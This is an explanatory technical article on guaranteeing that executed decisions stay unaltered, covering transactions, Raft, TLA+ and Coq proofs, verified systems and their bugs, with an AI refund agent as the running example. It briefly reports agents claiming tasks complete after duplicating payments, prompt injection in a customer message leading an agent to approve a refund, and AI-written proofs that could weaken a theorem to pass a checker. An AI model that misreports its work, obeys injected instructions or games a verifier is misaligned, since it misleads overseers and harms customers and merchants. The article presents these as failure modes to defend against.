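# Methods for guaranteeing that executed decisions stay unaltered, and their limits for learned components

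## What does it mean for a decision to stay fixed after it is executed?

Computer systems carry out decisions that people later rely on, such as a bank transfer or the release of a prescription. Such a decision stays fixed if nothing afterwards erases it, repeats it, rewrites it or attributes it to something else. The study of how to guarantee this, called the integrity of executed decisions, draws on database theory, distributed computing, control engineering and cryptography, and most of it is older than today's AI. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traced its central idea, the transaction, to contract law. A transaction is a group of actions that either all happen or none do, and whose effects survive later failures. The question has come up again with language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls outside services to carry them out. Some now send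 payments and messages.

For example, a customer requests a refund for order 42. The shop's AI agent checks the request against the refund policy, approves a refund of 240 euros and instructs a payment provider to pay it.

### Four things that can change

The record of the decision can change. The shop's log has a line with the order number, the amount and the time of approval. Anyone who can write to the database could change the amount from 240 to 24 or delete the line without moving any money.

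The effect of a decision can change while the record stays intact. The effect is the change that carrying out the decision makes in the world or in stored data, in this case a higher balance in the customer's account. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the documentation of a large payment company, describes several ways this can go wrong. If the customer has closed the account, the bank returns the money to the merchant's balance, which can take up to 30 days. For bank transfers and some other methods, the status "succeeded" means only that the money should arrive, and the refund goes back to an open status if the bank returns it. With direct debits, the customer may be credited twice if their bank credits them through a dispute while the merchant is refunding the same payment.

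Shops usually keep copies of their data on several servers, and these copies can become inconsistent. If one copy shows order 42 as refunded and another does not, an employee or a second agent who reads the stale copy may refund it again. Stripe caps total refunds at the original charge, so a second refund of 240 euros would go through only if the customer had paid at least 480. A shop that issues refunds as store credit would need its own cap, because Stripe's would not apply.

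The link between a decision and the model or policy that produced it can change as well. Suppose the shop later installs a new model and shortens its return period. A log line that reads only "approved by refund agent" now points to a model that never processed the request and a policy that did not yet exist. The amount, the payment and the copies are all correct, yet an auditor who asks why the customer got the money will reach the wrong answer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends that every outside effect include a reference to the records that justified it. If one of those records later proves wrong, the operator can use these references to find the limited set of effects that need correcting.

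A refund that a model approves today stays in place even if the model would refuse the same request tomorrow. A perfect log of the approval does not show whether the model would approve the request again.

### Where the commit point lies

A refund goes through six steps between the customer's request and settlement. The model proposes a refund, and a rule, a person or another program approves it. The system commits to it, the provider executes the payment, the shop records what happened, and someone or something confirms that the money arrived. Software often merges several of these steps, which makes failures hard to locate. In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping the steps separate. They distinguish choosing a tool from running it, and say that running it is no evidence that the intended change took place.

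The commit point is the last moment at which a system can withhold a decision's effect. Xu and colleagues place their "commitment boundary" earlier, at the point where a provisional interpretation enters stored state, a plan or a request that is ready to run. An approved refund waiting in a queue has crossed their boundary but not reached the commit point, because the shop can still remove it from the queue.

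Replicated databases commit first and execute afterwards. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a protocol that keeps identical logs of commands on a group of servers. One server, the leader, appends each new command to its log and sends it to the others. The new entry is committed once the leader that created it has copied it to a majority of the servers (a quorum). The leader executes the command and returns a result only after that. If the leader crashes before the entry is committed, a new leader may overwrite it. Once committed, the entry persists, and every available server eventually executes it.

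This order works well when the effect is stored data, but effects outside the computer need more care. Gray called an action "real" if nobody can undo it once it has happened, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. His rule was to hold such actions back until the transaction commits. The system first writes them to a log, and after the commit a recovery procedure carries them out, using sequence numbers to discard duplicates. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues discuss the same difficulty as the "output commit problem" in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. A cash machine cannot take back dispensed notes, so before dispensing them the system must make sure that it can recover the state that led to the payout.

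A tool-using agent often has no such stage, because its call to the payment service is itself the commit. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's side effect as committed when it becomes durable or visible from outside, and an external effect as committed when the system dispatches it. For order 42, that is when the request leaves the shop's server. The provider's rules can push this moment back somewhat, since Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds for a short time. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for transactional tool use, separates running a tool from settling its effect. In its travel booking example, the hold on a flight is refundable, the hotel reservation costs a fee to cancel, and the confirmation email is final once sent.

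When a system executes an action before recording it, a crash between the two steps leaves a paid refund that is missing from the shop's books. A lost reply causes a similar problem because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes, an error message from a web service does not prove that nothing happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that checking before retrying cannot fully solve this. After a timeout, the request may have disappeared or may still be on its way, and every check returns the same result in both cases until the late request arrives. To finish the job when the request has disappeared, an agent must eventually resend it. Because the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, it will also resend a request that is merely late, and the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if someone knows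 the longest possible delay. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that travels with the request so that the receiver executes it at most once.

Li also measured agents' behavior in 25,930 trial runs on six simulated services. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed. The duplicated actions included charges, posts and emails. Repeating a refund had no further effect in this simulation, so the figure doesn't apply directly to order 42, but it shows why confirmation has to come from the outside service rather than the agent's own report.

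### Preventing, detecting and repairing a change

A guarantee can prevent a change, detect it or repair it. A database that refuses a second refund on order 42 prevents the change. A tamper-evident log doesn't stop someone from altering an entry, but it lets an auditor discover the alteration. Repair usually works through compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier effect without erasing its record. Gray took this principle from bookkeeping, where accountants correct a mistake by adding an entry, never by altering the books.

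The refund is itself a compensating action for the original sale, but an imperfect one, because Stripe keeps the processing fee on the original charge. Other effects are even harder to reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email, which nobody can unsend. It also notes that compensation becomes harder when several agents act at once, since undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. After a mistaken payment, according to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), the software that directs an agent has only an idempotency identifier and a compensating action available.

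An unalterable record and an irreversible effect are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A log may permanently record a 240-euro payment even though the bank later sends the money back. Cash paid over the counter stays paid even if the shop loses the receipt. When a merchant refunds a card payment soon after the sale, Stripe may process the refund as a reversal, which returns the customer's money but leaves neither the charge nor the refund on the statement. Finality is the property that a committed decision will not be reversed under stated assumptions. It concerns the effect as well as the record, and the assumptions include who has the authority to order a reversal.

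### Four sources of change

Protection against one cause of change may be useless against another, so a guarantee must name the causes it covers.

Crashes are the most familiar threat to an executed decision. Durability means that a committed decision survives crashes and power loss. Raft achieves this by copying decisions across servers, so a cluster of five tolerates the failure of two. Ongaro and Ousterhout's guarantee covers servers that fail by stopping and networks that lose, delay, duplicate or reorder messages, but not servers that send false messages.

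Concurrent change can happen without a fault or bad intent. After the agent checks order 42 but before it pays, a colleague may refund the order by hand, or the customer may open a dispute. The interval between the check and the payment is the check-to-use gap. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) takes its requirement from older work on such races: the facts behind a successful check must stay protected until the system acts on them.

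Outside attackers may steal a password and edit the log, or redirect the payment on its way to the provider. They may also hide instructions in a customer's message that lead the agent to approve a refund it should have refused. In that case the decision was bad from the start, and a system that keeps decisions fixed will preserve it like any other.

The operator is the hardest source of alterations to exclude. The shop administers the database, holds the keys and runs all of the copies, so replication gives no protection if the shop itself wants to alter order 42 before a tax inspection. Protecting against the operator requires a party it doesn't control, such as a witness that stores or co-signs the latest state of the log.

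Defences against attackers and operators often use two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit gives a different one, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the key holder signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. Both tools depend on a trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. If the secret key is on the shop's server, that base includes the server and everyone who administers it.

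An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach, for example that the refunds on order 42 never add up to more than the customer paid. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite run is enough to show a violation, such as a forbidden second refund. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the provider pays every approved refund. No finite run can show that a liveness property is violated, because the payment might still come. A guarantee needs both kinds of property, since a shop that never pays anyone satisfies every safety property about refunds. Raft favours safety, in that slow messages or faulty clocks can stop the cluster from making progress but cannot make it return a wrong result.

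### Three families of methods

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to establish that a model of a system meets its requirements, usually written in temporal logic, in every possible run. It mainly addresses agreement among copies, but it can also address duplicated or missing effects if the model includes them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the requirement that one authorization produce at most one economic effect. In the Tempo session draft, one of the designs it covers, the total spent increases before the response is sent. Analysis of a model built in Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, revealed a run in which the response is lost, the client retries and the same cost is counted twice. The corrected design stores the request's key, cost and result in a single step, so that a retry returns the earlier result. Such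 proofs apply to the running program only if it matches the model.

Runtime assurance means monitoring a running system and intervening before it breaks a stated requirement. It addresses the effect and is most powerful before the commit point. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, applies an agent's changes to a separate copy of the local files and holds outgoing messages and calls. It then checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the current policy, and either releases everything or discards it. In a test of 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent committed a forbidden effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The test was small, and Cordon's developers ran it themselves. The design also limits the protection Cordon can offer, because it can roll back local files but cannot reverse a refund it has released.

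Cryptographic commitment fixes the content of a record at a particular time. When the agent approves the refund, the shop computes a hash of the log line and gives it to an outside witness. If anyone later changes 240 to 24, the hash of the altered line no longer matches. Long logs use Merkle trees so that one hash can cover many entries. The method covers the record, and also its link to the model and policy if the line includes hashes of both. It detects alteration but does not prevent it, and it does not affect the customer's bank balance. It also does not correct errors in the original entry, so if the shop logged the wrong model name, the hash will still match.

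## How can the requirement be stated exactly and proved?

Formal verification needs the requirement in a form that leaves no room for interpretation. For order 42, let the variable d hold the shop's decision. It starts empty, written ⊥, and can later take a value such as "refund 240 euros" or "reject". The decision is fixed if the following formula holds for every value v other than ⊥:

□(d = v ⇒ □(d = v))

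The box is the "always" operator of temporal logic, which describes how a system may change over time. The formula means that whenever d equals v, d stays equal to v from then on. The formula excludes ⊥ as a value of v because a variable that had to stay empty could never hold a decision.

### A variable that changes only once

TLA+, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of states and the steps between them, allows a shorter version:

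□[d = ⊥]_d

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) explains the general rule for the square brackets in its introduction to the language. A step satisfies [Next]_vars if either Next is true of it or the variables in vars keep their values. Here Next is d = ⊥, a condition on the state before the step, so every step that changes d must start from an empty d.

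The two versions are equivalent. Suppose every step obeys the short version and d equals 240 at some moment. Because d is non-empty, the next step must leave it unchanged, and so must every step after that. Conversely, if a step changed d from 240 to 24, or back to ⊥, d would no longer equal 240, which violates the long version. The short version is easier to prove because it concerns single steps.

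The requirement is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular step and nothing later can repair the run. For example, changing d back from 24 to 240 would be a second violation.

A shop can satisfy the formula without ever deciding anything, or while approving a forbidden refund. It can also pay twice, because d keeps the value "refund 240 euros" when the money goes out a second time. Ruling out the second payment requires adding to the model a variable n, which counts the payments made for order 42, and the invariant n ≤ 1.

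### The same requirement for several copies

A shop with five servers has five copies of d, and some copies receive a decision later than others. Raft numbers the positions in its log, so each position works like a separate decision variable. Its central requirement, State Machine Safety, is that if one server has applied an entry at some position, no other server ever applies a different entry there. A server applies an entry by executing its command on the server's own copy of the data. A slow server may not have applied an entry at position 7 yet, but when it does, it must execute the same command the others did.

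State Machine Safety requires that, at any moment, no two servers have applied different entries at the same position. It also requires each server to keep what it has applied, as in the one-variable formula. Without this second condition, one server could apply "refund" and discard it before another applied "reject", and the first condition would still hold at every moment.

Identical logs lead to identical data only if each command has the same result on every server. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues state this condition in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*: the program that Raft replicates must be deterministic. Language models are often not deterministic, so if the shop logged "ask the model about order 42", five servers could get five different answers. The shop should instead log the model's answer, such as "refund 240 euros for order 42", which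 every server can execute in the same way.

### Why two quorums cannot disagree

Suppose five servers vote on order 42, each votes once, and a decision needs three votes. If "refund" and "reject" both received three votes, the five servers would have cast six votes, so at least one must have voted twice, which the rules forbid. In general, two quorums of q servers out of n share at least 2q − n members, here 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so any two quorums overlap if each contains more than half of the servers.

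This argument fails if the shared server reports a vote for the refund to one group and a vote against it to the other, because both decisions then appear to have three votes. Protection against this kind of failure, called a Byzantine fault, requires a larger overlap. With four servers, at most one of them faulty, and quorums of three, any two quorums share at least 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 servers. At least one of these two is working correctly and voted only once, so both quorums must have chosen the same decision.

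Three servers are too few to tolerate one faulty server that may send false messages. The faulty server may also fail to answer, so the other two must be able to decide without it, and a quorum can have no more than two members. Two such quorums may share only one server, and it may be the faulty one. Tolerating f faulty servers takes 3f + 1 servers with quorums of 2f + 1, because any two quorums then share at least f + 1 servers, so at least one of them is not faulty. Some blockchains use the same arithmetic to declare a block final. Rahli, Vukotic and colleagues built Velisarios, a framework for reasoning about such protocols in the proof assistant Coq, and used it to produce a machine-checked proof of a crucial safety property.

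### How Raft can lose an entry that a majority has stored

Counting votes is enough for one round, but Raft goes through many rounds, called terms, because leaders crash. Each term has at most one leader, since a candidate needs a majority and each server votes only once per term. Every log entry records the term in which a leader first received it. A server votes for a candidate only if the candidate's log is at least as up to date as its own. One log is more up to date than another if its last entry has a later term, or if those terms are equal and it is longer.

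Even with these rules, a new leader can overwrite an entry that a majority of servers has stored. Call the servers A to E, and suppose they all have the same entry from term 1 at position 1. The table shows what each server has at position 2 by the end of each term.

| Term | Leader | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | refund | refund | empty | empty | empty |
| 3 | E | refund (down) | refund | empty | empty | reject |
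| 4 | A | refund | refund | refund | empty | reject (down) |
| 5 | E | refund (down) | reject | reject | reject | reject |

In term 2, A writes "refund" at position 2, copies it to B and crashes. C, D and E, which have not received the refund, elect E for term 3. E writes "reject" at position 2 of its own log and crashes before copying it. A restarts, wins term 4 with votes from B and C, and copies the refund to C, so three of the five servers now store it.

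Then A crashes again and E, now restarted, stands for election in term 5. E's last entry is from term 3, which is later than the last entries of B and C (term 2) and D (term 1), so all three vote for E. A Raft leader makes the other logs match its own, so "reject" replaces "refund" on B and C and fills the empty position on D.

If A had treated the refund as committed in term 4, it would have paid 240 euros, and the cluster would later have recorded a rejection. Raft's commit rule prevents this. A leader may commit an entry by counting its copies only if the entry is from the leader's own term. Older entries become committed when the leader commits a newer entry that follows them in the log. In term 4, A therefore cannot commit the refund, no matter how many servers store it, until it adds a new entry at position 3 and copies that entry to a majority.

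Once A, B and C have this new entry, their logs end in term 4. E's log ends in term 3, so B and C reject its vote request, and E can get only its own vote and D's. The rule stops the leader from declaring an entry committed, and so from executing it, while a later leader could still overwrite it. It does not save every entry that a majority has stored.

The general proof again uses the overlap between majorities. Suppose a leader commits an entry from its own term T and some later leader lacks the entry. Let U be the term of the first such later leader. A majority stored the entry and a majority elected the new leader, so at least one server both stored the entry and voted for that leader. This server stored the entry before it voted, because after voting in term U it would have rejected a message from the older term T. It still had the entry when it voted, since every leader in between had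 the entry and would not have replaced it.

The server voted for the new leader, so the new leader's log was at least as up to date as the voter's. If both logs ended in the same term, the new leader's log was at least as long and contained everything in the voter's log. If the new leader's log ended in a later term, the leader of that term created the last entry and already had the committed entry. Raft servers accept an entry only if the one before it matches, so a log that contains this last entry also contains everything that preceded it in that leader's log. In both cases the new leader has the committed entry, which contradicts the assumption.

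### Checking the argument by machine

People make mistakes in arguments like this one. The designers of Chord, a protocol for locating data across many computers, presented it as provably correct, but a later analysis with a model checker showed that it maintained none of its published invariants.

Machine-checked proofs usually depend on an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Many true conditions are not inductive. For example, Raft never has two leaders in one term, but this condition alone allows a state where term 4 has one leader and a candidate whose records wrongly show that a majority voted for it as well. The next step from that state could create a second leader. Raft never reaches such a state, but a step-by-step proof has to exclude it explicitly.

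Woos and colleagues exclude it with ghost variables, which record history for the proof and do not exist in the running program. One lists every vote a server has cast, and another lists the servers that voted for a given candidate in each term. The stronger invariant requires that a leader's list contain a majority of servers, that each server on it have a recorded vote for that leader, and that no server have voted for two candidates in one term. Two leaders in the same term would then share a server that voted for both, which the invariant forbids. The full proof of Raft needed 90 invariants.

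Model checking does not require finding such invariants. A program explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and reports any violation and the steps that led to it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (Khan, 2026) applied TLC, the model checker for TLA+, to agents that share a memory. The largest search that finished had two agents, one memory cell and up to three operations, and it covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds. With three agents and up to six or nine operations, TLC visited more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

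A violation in a small system of this kind also exists in larger ones, because the extra agents can stay idle. But if the program finds no violation, that proves nothing about sizes it didn't search. For example, a search limited to three elections would miss the overwritten refund, because that failure requires four.

Theorem proving covers systems of every size and runs of every length. A person writes the invariants and guides the proof, and software checks that each step follows. The check doesn't establish whether the theorem expresses what people wanted or whether its assumptions hold in practice. For example, if servers in the model can fail only by crashing, the theorem does not apply to servers that send false messages.

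### From the protocol to the running program

Refinement is the usual way to show that a running program matches the model behind a proof. The prover defines a function from program states to states of the simpler model, then shows that every program step corresponds either to a permitted step of the model or to no change in it. For order 42, d stays ⊥ while a server sends packets and updates its buffers, then changes to "refund 240 euros" when the decision commits. The subscript in □[d = ⊥]_d allows the steps before the commit, because steps that leave d unchanged always satisfy the formula.

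IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project, used refinement to verify two complete distributed systems. IronRSL replicates a program across servers with Paxos, an older protocol that serves the same purpose as Raft. IronKV spreads a data store over several machines. Together they have 5,114 lines of executable code, 1,400 lines of specification and 39,253 lines of proof. The work took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. IronRSL's peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified system's.

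Verdi, a framework from the University of Washington, relies on Coq. Woos and colleagues used it to verify an implementation of Raft. Not counting the framework, the implementation has 530 lines of code and the proof has 50,000 lines. About 5,000 lines of the proof come from earlier work, which had assumed several properties of Raft without proving them. The finished proof establishes linearizability, which means that clients get the same results as if a single server had executed their requests one at a time, with each request executed after all those answered before it was sent.

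Verdi's Raft has about 94 lines of proof for each line of code, and IronFleet has fewer than eight. The gap is a poor measure of the two protocols' relative difficulty, because IronFleet's language, Dafny, uses an automatic solver to fill in many proof steps.

The Verdi proof contains a statement much like the one-variable formula. Woos and colleagues call a property stable if, once it holds, every step preserves it. Their example, "at least one server has executed command c", is stable because servers never undo an execution. They use this to prove that whenever a client has received an answer to a command, some server has executed that command.

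In Verdi's Raft, each request carries an idempotency key, so the cluster executes a retried request only once. IronRSL's specification leaves this to the application, so a shop that built its refunds on IronRSL could execute a retried refund twice without contradicting the proof.

Both projects also left out features that a long-running service needs. Verdi's Raft cannot change its set of servers or shorten its log. IronFleet's proof does not cover recovery from a crash that wipes a server's memory but not its disk, so it does not establish durability across a restart. Both proofs also depend on the correctness of compilers, operating systems, hardware and a small amount of unverified code around the network, and researchers have since found bugs in such components.

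Trace validation is an alternative that takes less work for programs that already exist. Howard and colleagues recorded runs of Microsoft's C++ code for the Confidential Consortium Framework and checked whether their TLA+ model permits each one. The method doesn't require rewriting the program, but it covers only the recorded runs.

### Why a decision may never come

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that servers will agree if messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive and even one server may crash. This is because the other servers cannot tell a crashed server from a slow one. For any protocol that never produces conflicting decisions, they constructed a run in which the servers remain undecided forever.

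In that run d stays empty, so □[d = ⊥]_d holds at every step. The result limits termination, a liveness property, and does not affect a decision the servers have already made.

In Raft's simple version of the problem, servers that stand for election at the same time may split the vote so that nobody wins, and this could happen again in every later term. Raft makes this unlikely by having each server wait for a random time before it stands, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds. It also needs messages to arrive in much less time than these waits, and servers to run for much longer than that between crashes. If these conditions fail, Raft may stop making progress, but executed decisions stay unaltered.

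Proofs of progress need similar assumptions. IronFleet proves that IronRSL eventually replies to a client that keeps sending its request, provided that a majority of servers keep running and the network eventually delivers messages among them on time. The protocol's liveness proof took 7,869 lines, more than twice the 3,379 lines of proof that the protocol meets its specification. Woos and colleagues proved only safety.

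An impatient operator can still turn a delay into a safety problem. If a network failure separates two of the five servers from the other three, the two cannot commit anything. If the operator then tells them to continue on their own, their quorum of two shares no member with the others' quorum of three, so one side can approve the refund for order 42 while the other rejects it.

### Proofs for language-model agents that share data

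A replicated log can preserve a decision even if the facts behind it changed before the agent committed it. Khan, an independent researcher, studies this problem in systems where several language-model agents share memory. He divides an agent's work into reading data, generating a decision, which may take seconds or minutes, and writing the result. In his constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the flight booking, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books the flight for the 14th. The booking does not change after it is committed, so the one-variable formula holds, but the decision was out of date when it took effect.

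Khan calls this stale generation and defines three further anomalies. An operation may stay committed after the system cancels another operation it relied on. Effects may leave the system in a different order than the agent intended. An agent may call a tool that someone removed while the agent was working.

Giving each agent a consistent snapshot of the data does not prevent stale generation. In the counterexample TLC found, one agent reads an empty memory cell at time 0, a second agent writes to the cell at time 1, and the first commits at time 2. The snapshot was correct when the first agent took it but out of date by the commit. To prevent this, the system must either lock the data for the whole operation or check at the commit that everything the agent read is still current.

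Khan used Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, to prove defences against all four anomalies. Verus had to establish 274 separate statements, called proof obligations, and no proof assumes or skips a step. The evidence that the defences work with real agents varies.

Khan ran live models on three runtimes that protect against stale generation. Runtimes are the programs that coordinate the agents' access to shared data. One of the three is safe only if every operation writes to the shared memory, because it skips the check for operations that only read. In one workload, 3% of cases went undetected. For cancelled operations, Khan replayed real sessions from three families of models through the verified code. In 120 of these sessions a supervising agent withdrew a plan, and the code prevented the anomaly every time.

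The defences against reordered effects and removed tools have so far run only in simulation. The unprotected version failed in all 1,000 runs and the protected version in none. Khan designed these runs to trigger the failure, so they test the code but do not measure how often agents run into the problem in practice. Better evidence that such failures matter comes from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance. Khan reproduced an open bug there, in which one stored update silently overwrites another, and proved that a fix removes it.

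Protecting against stale generation moderately increases the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Checking at the commit added about 8% in one workload. Locking raised the number to as much as 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The proofs still depend on several things that Verus did not check. Khan lists two axioms about how the proof represents text as numbers and three placeholders for a future proof that the lock between parallel threads works correctly. The trusted computing base also includes Verus, its solver and its standard library.

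Khan's model also treats language models as deterministic, which deployed models usually are not. The theorems do not depend on this assumption, because they concern recorded reads and writes regardless of how an agent produced them. The assumption matters for determining whether fresh data would have led to another decision. When Khan tested this, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the agent's role.

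The most important limit for order 42 is that, in Khan's model, emails and payments can go out while an operation is still running, even though the operation commits all its changes to the shared memory at once. The check at the commit therefore protects the shop's money only if the shop follows Gray's rule and holds the payment request until the check has succeeded.

### Proofs written by AI

About 86% of the lines in IronFleet are proofs, so a language model that could write them would remove much of the labour. The work is also repetitive. While Woos and colleagues were developing their first proof of a Raft invariant, they had to update nearly every line each time they changed their plan.

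An unreliable author is less of a problem in verification than in most programming, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, whether a person or a model wrote it. The shop does not have to trust the model's reasoning, provided that the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one.

The checker does not test whether the theorem is the right one. A model that fails to prove □[d = ⊥]_d could add an assumption that makes the proof easy, or redefine d so that it no longer represents the refund. A person therefore still has to read the specification and every assumption. IronRSL's top-level specification is only 85 lines long, although the trusted code that connects it to the network adds more. Searching for skipped steps is not enough, since Khan's proofs contain none and still rely on axioms and placeholders.

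AI-written proofs could therefore remove much of the work of verification, but not all of it. How much they remove depends on how often a model can finish a proof about real systems code without expert help, and on how much work people must do to check what the model has proved.

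## Why can a verified system still lose or change a committed decision?

A shop that runs a verified replicated system still depends on unverified code, on disks and on the payment provider. A fault in any of these can erase the refund for order 42 or send it twice, even when the system's proof is correct.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for such faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a verified data store that keeps copies of its data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, and ran the programs while duplicating packets, cutting disk writes short and returning false errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. The work took more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol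 mistakes.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none in the protocols. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The other eleven affected the shim layer, the thin code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. In one crash, a function that Coq had generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't rule this out because it didn't account for memory.

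The most instructive bug for a payment system is that IronRSL's specification did not guarantee that each request would execute exactly once. The program executed each request only once by using sequence numbers to recognise repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also proved that the specification allows a single operation on a counter to leave it at any value.

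IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug. In their view, linearizability does not include exactly-once execution, and the application can remove duplicates itself. They added a source code comment saying so. The released program never duplicated anything, but a later programmer could have broken its duplicate check without any warning from the verifier.

Verdi's data-loss bug was in the unverified code that saves a server's state to disk. That code recorded each event in a file and, after every 1,000 events, replaced the file with a snapshot of the full state. It deleted the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left the server with neither. Verdi's proof assumes that a restarted server still has its saved state.

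A bug in IronFleet's build tool made it report that a program had passed verification if the prover crashed, even when the program asserted something false. The developers have fixed the bug, but AI-written proofs would be especially vulnerable to similar ones.

These results support two readings. The first is that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. A verified component fails only if a mistake in the code coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, which is unlikely. The second reading is that the guarantee still failed, because a correct protocol doesn't help a customer whose refund was lost with a snapshot.

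Both readings are accurate, since one concerns the protocol and the other the whole service. The study does not measure how much safer verification makes a service, because the three verified systems were research prototypes, while the unverified ones were far larger and had many users. It does show that testing helps in the faulty parts, which usually had only a few hundred lines of code. Tests aimed at those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

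### Checking Microsoft's code against a model

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs Azure Confidential Ledger, Microsoft's service for append-only records. Its protocol is derived from Raft, but a CCF leader executes a request and replies before any other server has a copy. Microsoft chose this design because the secure hardware CCF first used had too little memory to hold many pending replies.

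A transaction is still pending at this first reply. It becomes committed once a majority of servers have stored both it and a later signature transaction, which contains the leader's signature and a hash covering the whole log (the root of a Merkle tree). If the leader fails too early, the transaction becomes invalid. The client can check the status later with the identifier it receives, which consists of the term and the log position. Once a transaction is committed, so are all earlier ones from the same term.

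An agent that treats the first reply as final could pay out a 240-euro refund that later becomes invalid. This would not violate CCF's guarantee, because CCF never reported the refund as committed. The shop has to hold the payment until the status changes to committed.

Howard and colleagues compared a TLA+ model with recorded runs of the C++ code. The model has 17 kinds of step. A test program ran several servers under one clock and injected faults such as lost or delayed messages, while 15 added log statements recorded every message and change of role. The model checker then checked each line of each recording for a step of the model that matched the recorded values.

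The recordings contain the length of each server's log but not its entries, and they don't show when the network lost a message. The checker tries possibilities for the missing information, and a recording passes if at least one run of the model fits all of it. If none fits, the code, the model or the logging is wrong, and an engineer has to find out which. Developing the first version that worked for most recordings took about two engineer-months.

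This work and the model checking around it uncovered six serious bugs, and Microsoft fixed all of them before they affected customers. In one, the code lacked a commit rule, so a new leader could commit an entry from an earlier term by counting copies. This is how a rejection could overwrite the refund in the five-server Raft example. The first fix passed every test, but months later, simulation of a more accurate model showed that the fix violated safety.

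Another bug could elect two leaders in the same term while servers were being changed. Suppose C leads a cluster of A, B and C, and adds D, E, F and G in one step. C copies the change to the new servers but crashes before A and B receive it. CCF counted the votes of old and new servers together, so D could win with the votes of the four new servers out of seven. In the same term, A, which knows only the old cluster, could win with its own vote and B's. The correct rule also requires a majority of the old cluster, which D cannot get. Microsoft's operators had always added or removed one server at a time, which cannot cause this failure, so the bug stayed hidden until the model checker found it in a 48-hour search.

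Two bugs made the leader miscount copies. A follower rejects a message when its log does not match the leader's. Because the code reused a variable, such a rejection could lead the leader to commit more entries. A follower could also acknowledge entries beyond those it had just received, even if its versions conflicted with the leader's. Either bug could make the leader report a refund as committed when too few servers had stored it.

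Only one bug removed entries that CCF had properly committed. An outdated rejection could prompt the leader to resend entries that the follower already had. The follower treated the overlap as a conflict and rolled back its own log, including committed entries, before adding the resent ones. Existing tests had triggered this bug but still passed because they didn't check for it. Comparing the recordings with the model revealed it.

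The sixth bug affected progress. A server leaving the cluster could stop answering too early, which could leave the other servers permanently stuck, though every committed decision would remain intact.

Howard and colleagues also found that a leader that has lost its position but has not yet been notified can answer a read request from old data. Microsoft has chosen to keep this behaviour. An employee who sees that data could refund order 42 twice, even though the committed refund is safe.

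### A testing company's account of Raft

Antithesis sells a platform that runs distributed systems under simulated faults. In a 2026 account of the company's own tests, Lim and two colleagues report bugs in every Raft implementation they tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. They write that all of these bugs violated State Machine Safety and that network faults alone could trigger them.

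In the test, three servers received random commands, and each kept a running hash of everything it had executed. In one run the hashes matched for 243 commands, and then one server executed a different 244th command from the other two.

The account explains how this can happen in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. Suppose a server still acts as leader for term 4 when a client sends it a command. Just before the server writes the command to its log, a separate thread processes a message from the leader of term 5 and updates the server's current term to 5. The old leader then labels its log entry with term 5. The real leader may have put a different command at the same position under the same term. Raft identifies an entry by its position and term, so its consistency check passes, and the servers may execute different commands.

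Antithesis has a commercial interest in showing that such bugs are common. It gives full details for only one product, but it has published that bug report and test, so others can examine the claim. Lim concludes more broadly that verification covers a model and not the implementation. This is true of HashiCorp Raft, whose programmers translated the protocol by hand, but not of IronFleet or Verdi, whose proofs cover executable code.

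### Answering before the record is safe

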